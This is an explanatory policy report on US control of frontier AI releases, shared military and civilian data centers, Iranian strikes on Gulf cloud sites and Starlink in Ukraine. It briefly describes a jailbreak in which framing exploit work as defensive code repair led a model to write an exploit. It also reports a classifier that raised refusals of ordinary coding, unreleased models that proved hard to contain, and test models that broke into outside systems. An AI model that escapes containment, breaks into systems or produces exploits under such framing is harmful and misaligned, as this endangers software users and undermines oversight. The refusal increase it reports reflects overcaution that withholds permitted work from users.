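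The public evidence for the recall is weak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass, or "jailbreak". The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, as a defender would. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

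Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders who had Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, since the other models were already available. If the results are right, cutting off foreigners' access to Fable did not deprive them of the ability Amazon had reported.

The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The Cairo Review considers it possible that classified information played a part, but unlikely that it was the main reason.

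Anthropic got its models back by changing Fable and promising the government more cooperation. It worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of ordinary coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought the old safeguards were strong, the case for the recall looks even weaker.

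The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day, almost three weeks after sales had stopped. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos, although foreign organizations also run software that criminals attack.

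Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff, compute and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that buyers in Anthropic's planned share sale would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will.

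These promises were easier for Anthropic to make than the concessions it had refused the Pentagon, because it had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It objected more to how officials had used their power in June than to the fact that they had it.

Developers and officials had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would make the next decision less arbitrary, but governments may hesitate to rely on one that developers wrote.

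Amazon's role could matter in later cases. A cloud company that hosts a model can test it, knows a lot about its safeguards and can get the government's attention. The Cairo Review suggests that such companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Amazon may have been sincere in its warning, but it was both a partner of Anthropic, with an interest in its success, and a competitor, with an interest in its failure. A formal process could at least require companies to declare such interests.

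The restriction strengthened calls abroad for countries to control their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do much more damage.

### What the government can require

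Export controls are the most forceful tool the US government has used or considered for controlling the release of AI models. Most of the other tools depend on the developers' consent.

| Tool | What it offers the government | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Power to bar foreigners, which can lead a developer to withdraw a model completely | Binding and immediate |
| Executive order of June 2 | Early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and a say in who gets them next | Voluntary for developers |
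| Testing agreements with CAISI | Evaluation of models before release | Voluntary |
| Equity in AI developers | Dividends, votes or board seats, depending on the shares | No published terms |
| White House Accord | Promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |

Trump signed the executive order ten days before the Fable restriction. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it after calls that reportedly came from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days of early access (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026), but the final text set a maximum of 30 days.

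Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, so ordinary customers may wait considerably longer than the 30 days that news reports often give.

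The order gives the NSA a larger role in a process that had belonged mainly to CAISI, a civilian body that writes tests and standards. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations of models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The NSA also spies on foreign governments, which gives it its own reason to want early access to a model.

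The section on access to models expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. But a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Fable. An administration official then told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A developer can still decline to join the voluntary program, but it now knows that the government might act against its model as it did against Fable if officials find a problem after launch.

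Legal scholars had expected the government to have less power. Ball and Frazier argued in May that the president probably could not force developers to submit models for vetting. They found no good fit in the Defense Production Act or two other laws, but they did not discuss export controls. Although those controls do not require a developer to hand over a model for testing, they let the government make an untested release very expensive. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so the restriction ended without a court deciding whether it was lawful.

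Few people know exactly how the voluntary program works. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic traveled to Washington on August 4 to review a draft of the framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Two days later, Fortune noted that the public still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

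In early June Trump showed interest in the public owning stakes in leading AI developers, according to The Cairo Review, which points to the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a 10% stake would have been worth $96.5 billion. Such a stake might come with a few votes, a seat on the board or only a share of the profits.

Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If a recall reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, a government with a 10% stake would lose about $4.8 billion. It might therefore hesitate to restrict a dangerous model, or it might treat Anthropic more gently than a competitor. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further by mentioning "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, but The Cairo Review interprets this as emergency planning rather than immediate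 policy.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, is much gentler. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. They signed after a series of incidents in which models under test had broken into outside systems, including several that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. As Mascellino (2026) explained in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control:

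- Internal controls on models during training and use, including against hacking.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers gives the government access to a model or a say over its customers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the agreement but called it only "a start".

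The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They face no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

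The auditors could therefore start work a month before anyone has agreed on the minimum controls they should expect to find. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under accounting rules and can face legal penalties for bad audits.

### Secrets that companies share with the state first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

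Cryptography protects data with calculations that are easy for someone who has the secret key and extremely hard for anyone else. A mathematical weakness makes those calculations easier without the key, but they may still be impractical. A discovery that cut the time needed from a billion years to a million would worry mathematicians without endangering anyone's bank account, whereas one that cut it to a week would be a disaster. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

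US agencies had already announced the discoveries on December 2, but their notices differed on how serious the threat was. A notice from the NSA alone called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be right if the danger is to secrets that must be kept for decades. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. At least one close ally therefore learned more than the public did.

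Secrecy makes more sense here than it did for Fable's safeguards. A programmer can often fix a software flaw in days, but replacing the cryptography in a large organization may take years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline forward to the first half of 2027. If they published their methods now, attackers could use them before most organizations had finished switching.

The arrangement still gives the US government an advantage. The government learned of weaknesses in systems used worldwide before most of their users did, and breaking foreign codes is part of the NSA's job. However, the NSA publicly urged the most sensitive US networks to switch faster. Foreign governments could read the same warning and protect themselves, so an agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason not to publish it.

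Some of the most valuable models may never reach customers. Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies' internal models were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

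Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. The cryptography findings support Anthropic's point, since unreleased models had already produced knowledge that could do great harm if leaked. A developer can also benefit from a model it refuses to sell by using it to write software and do research.

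The June order does little here because its 30 days of government access come before a planned release to trusted partners. If the developer never plans to release a model, there is no such deadline. The developer can ask the government to assess a model during development, but it doesn't have to. The accord covers training, but its auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, not to the government or the public.

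### Does early access protect the public?

Ball and Frazier make a practical case for letting the government see models early. Developers may learn what a model can do weeks or months before the hospitals, small businesses and local governments it could endanger. If CAISI tested the model two or three weeks before release, it could pass its findings to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could help others prepare. They give the example of a powerful hacking model that appears days before an election. A losing candidate could claim, even if it were untrue, that someone had used it to attack the voting systems.

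The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can act. If a new model reveals N serious flaws and defenders fix r of them each day, the number left after T days is

N − rT.

If defenders had 1,000 flaws to fix and repaired 20 a day, 30 days of early access would leave 400 open. Fixing them all would take 50 days. If a competitor released a similar model after ten days, 800 would still be open to attackers. Early access can help even then if defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, but it works best when no comparable model is on public sale.

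It also depends on the government sharing what it learns. Under the June order, agencies were to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check vulnerabilities and distribute repairs, and to make defensive tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not require the NSA to report every flaw it finds using a company's model. If the NSA kept 20 of the 1,000 flaws secret for spying, everyone using the affected software would remain exposed. Keeping flaws secret becomes more dangerous as other countries' models improve, because their intelligence agencies can find the same ones.

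The strongest objections concern who else gets access and who makes the rules. In September a coalition of nearly 30 groups, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that a secret process for priority access would weaken public accountability and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Large developers can discuss the rules with officials and prepare for them. Trusted partners may also gain a commercial advantage. For example, a bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before a competitor knows what to repair.

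These objections apply more to the secrecy than to early access. The government could keep its test questions and the flaws it finds confidential while publishing who decides which models are covered, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal. It could also set public criteria for choosing partners, such as how many people depend on their systems. The coalition accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons.

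The Fable episode also exposed a problem with relying on voluntary disclosure. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the restriction could discourage developers from being open with the government. A researcher who finds a jailbreak might now tell only the developer, for fear that officials will shut down the model. Anthropic promised to share more, but it was trying to end a ban at the time. Dean Ball, who had co-written a proposal for voluntary testing in May, called the government's use of export controls "simply cartoonish".

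On the public evidence, a short period of government testing before release seems worthwhile for models with exceptional hacking abilities. Using export controls to recall Fable does not seem worthwhile, because the government did not show that Fable posed any danger beyond those weaker models already posed. Congress could let officials delay releases but require them to justify each delay to a judge. It would also have to decide whether the law covered models that developers keep for internal use, since a law that applied only to releases would give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models internal.

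## Data centers shared by soldiers and civilians in the United States and the Gulf

The Commerce Department stopped sales of Fable by sending Anthropic a letter. Taking control of the computers that run a model would be slower, because the buildings that house them usually serve many other customers. Armed forces share most of their AI compute with civilian customers. They rent space in commercial clouds, and in the United States they have begun offering land on their bases to companies that build data centers. Sharing gives them access to far more chips than they own, but it can turn a data center that a bank uses into a military target. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

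### Which parts soldiers and civilians can share

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Military and civilian users can share most of the infrastructure around the computers. For unclassified work they can share the computers too, so one server might process an army's travel claims in the morning and a shop's orders in the afternoon. Cloud companies use software to keep customers apart, but agencies don't trust software alone to protect secrets.

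| Part | Unclassified work | Secret and top secret work |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and cooling | Shared | Often shared, with extra backup |
| Building | Shared | A separate building or a locked, accredited area |
| Chips | Shared, or reserved for government customers | Reserved |
| Network | Encrypted links over the internet | A separate network with no ordinary internet connection |
| Staff | Ordinary company staff, or US citizens for sensitive data | Citizens with security clearances |

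A cloud region is a group of data centers that serves one area. Amazon opened an isolated region for top secret work in 2014, under a $600 million contract with the CIA, and another for secret work in 2017. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run classified clouds, and all four companies share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The companies pay for and own these data centers, and agencies pay for what they use. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of extra capacity for government customers, across its classified and unclassified government regions. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

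Sharing data centers saves money partly because military demand is uneven. Suppose an army needs 10 MW of compute in peacetime and 50 MW in a war. If it owned all 50, four-fifths would stand idle most of the time. If it rented, it would pay for only 10 in peacetime but would have to find another 40 when a war began. A classified cloud region saves less because ordinary customers can't use its spare chips.

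### How quickly a state could take over commercial compute

For unclassified work, an agency with a cloud account can start using idle chips within minutes, but idle chips are hard to find. An advanced AI chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a 100 MW site can power roughly 50,000. If the Pentagon wanted 5,000 of them, the owner would have to move other customers off them.

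Reassigning some of a data center's chips is fairly easy when they are answering users' questions, since the remaining chips can carry on and people wait longer. It is harder during training, when tens of thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. Removing a tenth of them could halt the whole run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they would probably lose only hours of work, but they would have to continue on fewer chips. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would not make more chips available.

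Classified work takes much longer to move. Engineers need secure rooms, a connection to the right network and staff with clearances, and officials have to approve all of it. Even though classified clouds were already running, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

Moving equipment to classified work is also hard to undo, because a computer that has stored secrets can't easily go back to ordinary users. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, ran open research on its El Capitan supercomputer for several months before moving it to a classified network. A state that expects to need commercial chips for secret work in a war therefore has to prepare secure space in advance.

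### Private data centers on military bases

The Army hopes to get such space without paying for construction. In March 2026 it chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas. CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds managed by KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the sites. The leases would last 50 years, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

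In return the Army would get a share of the compute, which The Washington Times (2026) reported was for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Carlyle would use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. The Army's announcement does not include the size of its share, but even a small one could matter. Fort Bliss might eventually use 3 GW, and one percent of that is 30 MW, about as much as El Capitan uses.

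Planning is much further along than construction. Army officials want 100 MW of compute at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027 and the full 3 GW by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 GW of generating capacity in total. In April, officials had not decided who would build the power plant, but they thought it would most likely run on natural gas. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, citing a journalist at Military.com, reports that Carlyle has now leased the land. The Army had said only that the deal was "not yet final".

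In November the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Sierra Army Depot in California. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) describes 25-year leases with a possible extension and a January 18, 2027 deadline for proposals. The Army will consider proposals for a power plant alone, but any data center must come with a power plant. Developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). This backup power may be as valuable as the computing capacity to bases that depend on civilian utilities.

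The Air Force plans to be even less involved with the computers, sharing land and possibly electricity with commercial data centers but not necessarily any chips. In October 2025 it offered 3,101 acres at five bases, and bidders had to pay at least fair market value, Breaking Defense reported. Each project had to cost at least $500 million and use at least 100 MW, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that the sites are mainly for commercial use and that the service neither requires nor guarantees that it will use them. The Air Force would receive rent in cash or in kind. Where the developer builds a dedicated power supply, the service would also get the first option on power during a grid outage. It would try to move the base fence so that the developer's staff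 could reach the site without passing through military security.

Nobody bid for Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, one of the five, by the May 2026 deadline, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Unused land alone was evidently not enough to attract a developer there. Bases may appeal to developers more as a way around local opposition. About three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area in an August 2026 poll cited by Cook. *In These Times* reports that voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict data centers in the midterm elections. A federal lease gives local voters less say over the land, though it does not settle disputes over water and air pollution.

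### Energy Department sites and the Genesis Mission

The largest project on federal land is at Portsmouth in southern Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan for 10 GW of new power generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the data center, and held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would rent the capacity for 20 years to train frontier models and serve customers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) instead gives the lease as 10 years, and puts the computing capacity at 8 GW on a mix of private and federal land. Nvidia will supply all the AI chips and guarantee up to $105 billion of the financing.

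The government's influence comes from the power supply, which resulted from a 2025 trade deal with Japan. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the electricity while the companies were still negotiating. Lutnick's department also imposed the export controls on Fable, so an AI developer now has more than one reason to stay on good terms with it.

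Most of the benefits that the Department of Energy advertises are for electricity customers. SB Energy has promised to make surplus power available to the public grid and to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission equipment.

A second project, a 1 GW data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for it (NNSA, 2026). The data center would run on natural gas at first and on advanced nuclear reactors later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*.

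The Department of Energy is also sharing computers with companies. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform for civilian science and national security. The following month, 24 organizations agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The government had already begun arranging new machines with chip companies. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, AMD and its partners agreed to supply two supercomputers and much of the capital, while the department provides the site and both sides share the computing time. At Argonne in Illinois, Nvidia and Oracle planned a machine with 100,000 chips that would use about 200 MW.

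| Project | Who pays and owns | Planned capacity | What the government receives | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | Carlyle | 100 MW, rising to 3 GW | A share of the compute | Conflicting accounts of whether the lease is final |
| Dugway | CyrusOne | 1 GW | A share of the compute | Opening planned for fiscal 2029 |
| Nine more Army bases | Winning bidders | Depends on the bids | 14 days of backup power, among other terms | Bids due in January 2027 |
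| Air Force bases | Winning bidders | At least 100 MW each | Rent, and the first option on some power in an outage | No bid at Arnold |
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 8 GW of compute | Surplus power and new transmission for the public grid | Ceremonial start in March 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Terms under negotiation | Developer chosen in July 2026 |
| Amazon's government regions | Amazon | Nearly 1.3 GW extra | Isolated cloud services, for a fee | Construction planned to start in 2026 |
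| Genesis Mission | Laboratories and companies share the cost | About 200 MW for the largest machine | Computing time and access to models | First new machines planned for 2026 |

### How much compute the state owns

El Capitan, one of the most powerful machines the US government owns, has about 44,500 AMD processors. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at a single site in Memphis. OpenAI plans to rent 8 GW of data center capacity in Ohio, enough to run about 4 million chips at 2 kilowatts each.

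The proposed AI Arsenal would narrow the gap but not close it. DefenseScoop reported that it would pay for several "hardened" data centers cleared for top secret work and for their first chips. Smith's article on the Ohio site mentions a separate purchase of Nvidia chips that could reach $350 billion. If that purchase covers all 8 GW, the chips cost about $44 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the whole $29.5 billion requested for the AI Arsenal would buy chips for less than 0.7 GW, with nothing left for buildings.

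The same price raises doubts about the Army's plans. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the two projects at 3.5 to 4 GW. At that price, $4 billion would buy only about 90 MW of chips, so it can cover little more than a first stage. Tenants could bring their own chips, as they often do, but Carlyle would then need to find customers willing to spend more than $100 billion to fill Fort Bliss. If it couldn't, the Army would be entitled to a percentage of a much smaller data center.

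### The AI campuses in the Gulf

Gulf governments have money, energy and ambitions to sell AI abroad, but they need American chips. In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building the campus. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that OpenAI and Oracle planned to operate, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced plans for up to 500 MW of Nvidia chips over five years.

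The US government attached conditions because it feared that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. American companies were to run the data centers on the Abu Dhabi campus and sell their own cloud services from them. The UAE promised stronger protections against diverting American technology and agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

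The first licenses for the Gulf companies were far smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use about 70 MW, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned power capacity, though American companies can seek their own licenses.

Under these agreements, Gulf money pays for much of the infrastructure, while the US government controls the supply of chips and influences who may use them. The host country keeps the land and the power supply. In a dispute, the UAE could cut the electricity and the US could block replacement chips, so neither could easily run the campus without the other. The conditions deal with smuggling and unauthorized users, but the war with Iran also exposed the buildings to the danger of attack.

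### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck targets in and around Dubai in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Amazon said in its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, that "objects" had hit one of its UAE data centers at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time, "creating sparks and fire". Around 60 cloud services went down.

Amazon later confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A drone strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure. The attacks damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to put out the fires damaged some equipment, according to the company's statement in Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*.

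Amazon divides each region into zones, which are separate groups of data centers with their own power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones. A business that keeps copies of its systems in two zones can normally keep running if one fails. If customers had spread their copies evenly among the three possible pairs of zones, a third would have lost both copies. The rest would have kept one copy, but they would all have needed the surviving zone at once. This design works well against fires and power cuts, which seldom hit two sites on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit two sites together.

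The outages affected banking, payments, food delivery, ride-hailing and business software, Kahn (2026) reported. Some disruption lasted at least ten days. On March 23 Amazon confirmed a second outage in Bahrain after drone activity nearby. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) noted that the company did not say whether the facility was damaged. Amazon again asked customers to move their work to other regions, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

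Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had targeted the Bahrain data center because the center hosted US military work. The claim is plausible because the US military uses Amazon's cloud for work including the unclassified version of Claude, and the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain. But the military could have been running that work in any of Amazon's cloud regions. The Pentagon did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations, so the civilian losses are much better documented than any military effect.

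### When the law of war allows such an attack

International law has no special category for dual-use buildings. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is either a civilian object, which nobody may attack, or a military objective. The UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol. Iran and the United States have signed but not ratified it, though its basic rules on targets also bind them as customary law.

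A data center becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Servers that choose targets from drone video would probably meet the first condition, but servers that store a navy's cafeteria menus would not. The second condition is harder to meet in a cloud, because destroying the building may achieve little if the software moves to another country within minutes.

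Even when a target passes both tests, an attack is lawful only if the attacker expects that the harm to civilians will not be excessive compared with the military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one where an attack is likely to harm civilians least. For example, if cutting one cable would disconnect the military users, bombing the whole building would be hard to justify.

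Lawyers disagree about how to count lost services. Patient deaths caused by a hospital's records going offline would count if the attacker could have foreseen them, but a late dinner delivery would not. A week without card payments falls somewhere in between. The treaty refers to civilian deaths, injuries and damaged objects, and governments wrote it before businesses relied on remote computers.

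Whether Iran's attacks were lawful depends on facts that are not public, especially what the computers were doing and what Iran knew about it. The claim that a data center was "hosting military workloads" is too vague to settle this. Even if the claim was true in Bahrain, it would not justify the direct hits on two buildings in the UAE, because Iran would need evidence about each building.

American officials have made it harder for the United States to object to attacks on its data centers. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army" when announcing the base projects. Fortune (2026) reported that the retired general David Deptula used the same phrase about data, arguing that nearly every military function depends on storing and processing it. An enemy can quote such statements, although whether a data center is a lawful target depends on how it is used. The Pentagon's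 legal manual also accepts attacks on objects that sustain a war effort economically, a broader view than most countries take. By that standard, a cloud company that earned money for an enemy government might be a target even if it handled no military data.

Defenders must also, as far as feasible, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Representative Veronica Escobar raised a similar concern about Fort Bliss in a May letter to Driscoll. She objected that the site was beside the base's fence and close to homes, although the base is larger than Rhode Island, and that the Army had not finished assessing the risk of attack (Escobar, 2026). Army representatives had told her that sites farther inside the base would interfere with training.

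### Does sharing protect a data center or endanger it?

A shared data center might deter an attacker that feared harming civilians or provoking the other countries whose companies use it, but it did not deter Iran. US sanctions kept Iranian companies off Amazon's cloud, so Iran had little to lose from the outage. An attacker whose own banks ran on the same servers would have more reason to hesitate.

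It is less clear that military use prompted the attack. Iran gave it as the reason, but a government that has bombed a civilian company has an interest in claiming a military purpose. Iranian forces also reportedly struck Dubai's port at Jebel Ali in the same period. They might have hit Amazon simply because it was a valuable American business within range. The case does show that sharing data centers gives an attacker a justification for striking them, and that civilians suffer much of the harm.

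Sharing can still make the armed forces harder to disable. Suppose a military needs 10 MW of compute. It could build one 10 MW site for itself or rent 1 MW in each of ten 10 MW commercial sites. Destroying the dedicated site would eliminate all the military compute and no civilian compute, while destroying one shared site would eliminate a tenth of the military compute and 9 MW of civilian compute. An enemy would have to destroy all ten shared sites to eliminate all the military compute. Renting therefore protects the military, but it exposes nine times as much civilian compute as the military uses. Ten small military sites would protect it just as well without endangering civilian customers, but they would cost more to build and guard.

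Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, argued that servers need protection and that a military installation can provide it. His argument is good for thieves and saboteurs but weaker for a country with long-range missiles, which might already be targeting the base. Distance has so far protected data centers inside the United States from the kind of attack that Amazon suffered in the Gulf.

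Some governments will conclude that they need their own compute. In a paper published a month after the strikes, Bego describes a wider push for "sovereign" AI, in which countries accept higher costs or less mature technology to depend less on foreign suppliers, but that push began before the war. The Pentagon official who explained the AI Arsenal to DefenseScoop spoke of buying power and strategic advantage, not of Iran. The plan for hardened buildings at several sites would help protect against attack, whatever the motive for it.

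Owning compute gives a government more control over it in a crisis, but Ukraine's experience suggests that ownership may do little to protect it. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could move to commercial clouds, and Amazon and Microsoft helped copy it abroad. Russia hit a Ukrainian government data center with a missile early in the war, according to Microsoft, but by then many of the records were in other countries. Ukraine gave up some control over its data in exchange for this protection, which a Gulf state would forgo by keeping all its AI compute at home.

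## Starlink and Starshield: one company's network in civilian and military use

Copying records abroad protected Ukraine's government, but its soldiers still needed a way to communicate. As Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for help. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had been selling satellite internet to households since 2020 under the name Starlink. SpaceX switched on the service in Ukraine within hours, and the first terminals arrived two days later.

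Ukrainian units came to rely on Starlink for messages, artillery targeting and video from drones, and later mounted terminals on the drones. The US government now buys a military version, Starshield, and pays for Ukraine's use of it. In October and November 2026, Ukraine's fastest drones lost their Starshield connections near the front, and it is still unclear who made that decision.

### How a household service came to steer drones

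Older communications satellites sit about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and down, so a pilot steering a drone by video sees the result of each command roughly half a second late. Starlink's satellites fly at around 550 kilometers, where the same trip takes about four thousandths of a second, although the rest of the network adds some delay. The shorter delay helps with video calls, online games and flying a drone after a moving target.

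A satellite in low orbit covers only a small part of the Earth and passes over it in minutes, so continuous coverage requires a large number of them. SpaceX counted about 9,600 in orbit at the end of March 2026. Ukraine covers about 0.12% of the Earth's surface, so if the satellites were spread evenly, only about 11 would be directly above the country at any moment, while the rest served other places or crossed empty ocean. A military network with the same coverage would need nearly as many satellites even if it had only one customer, so sharing the cost with households is unusually valuable.

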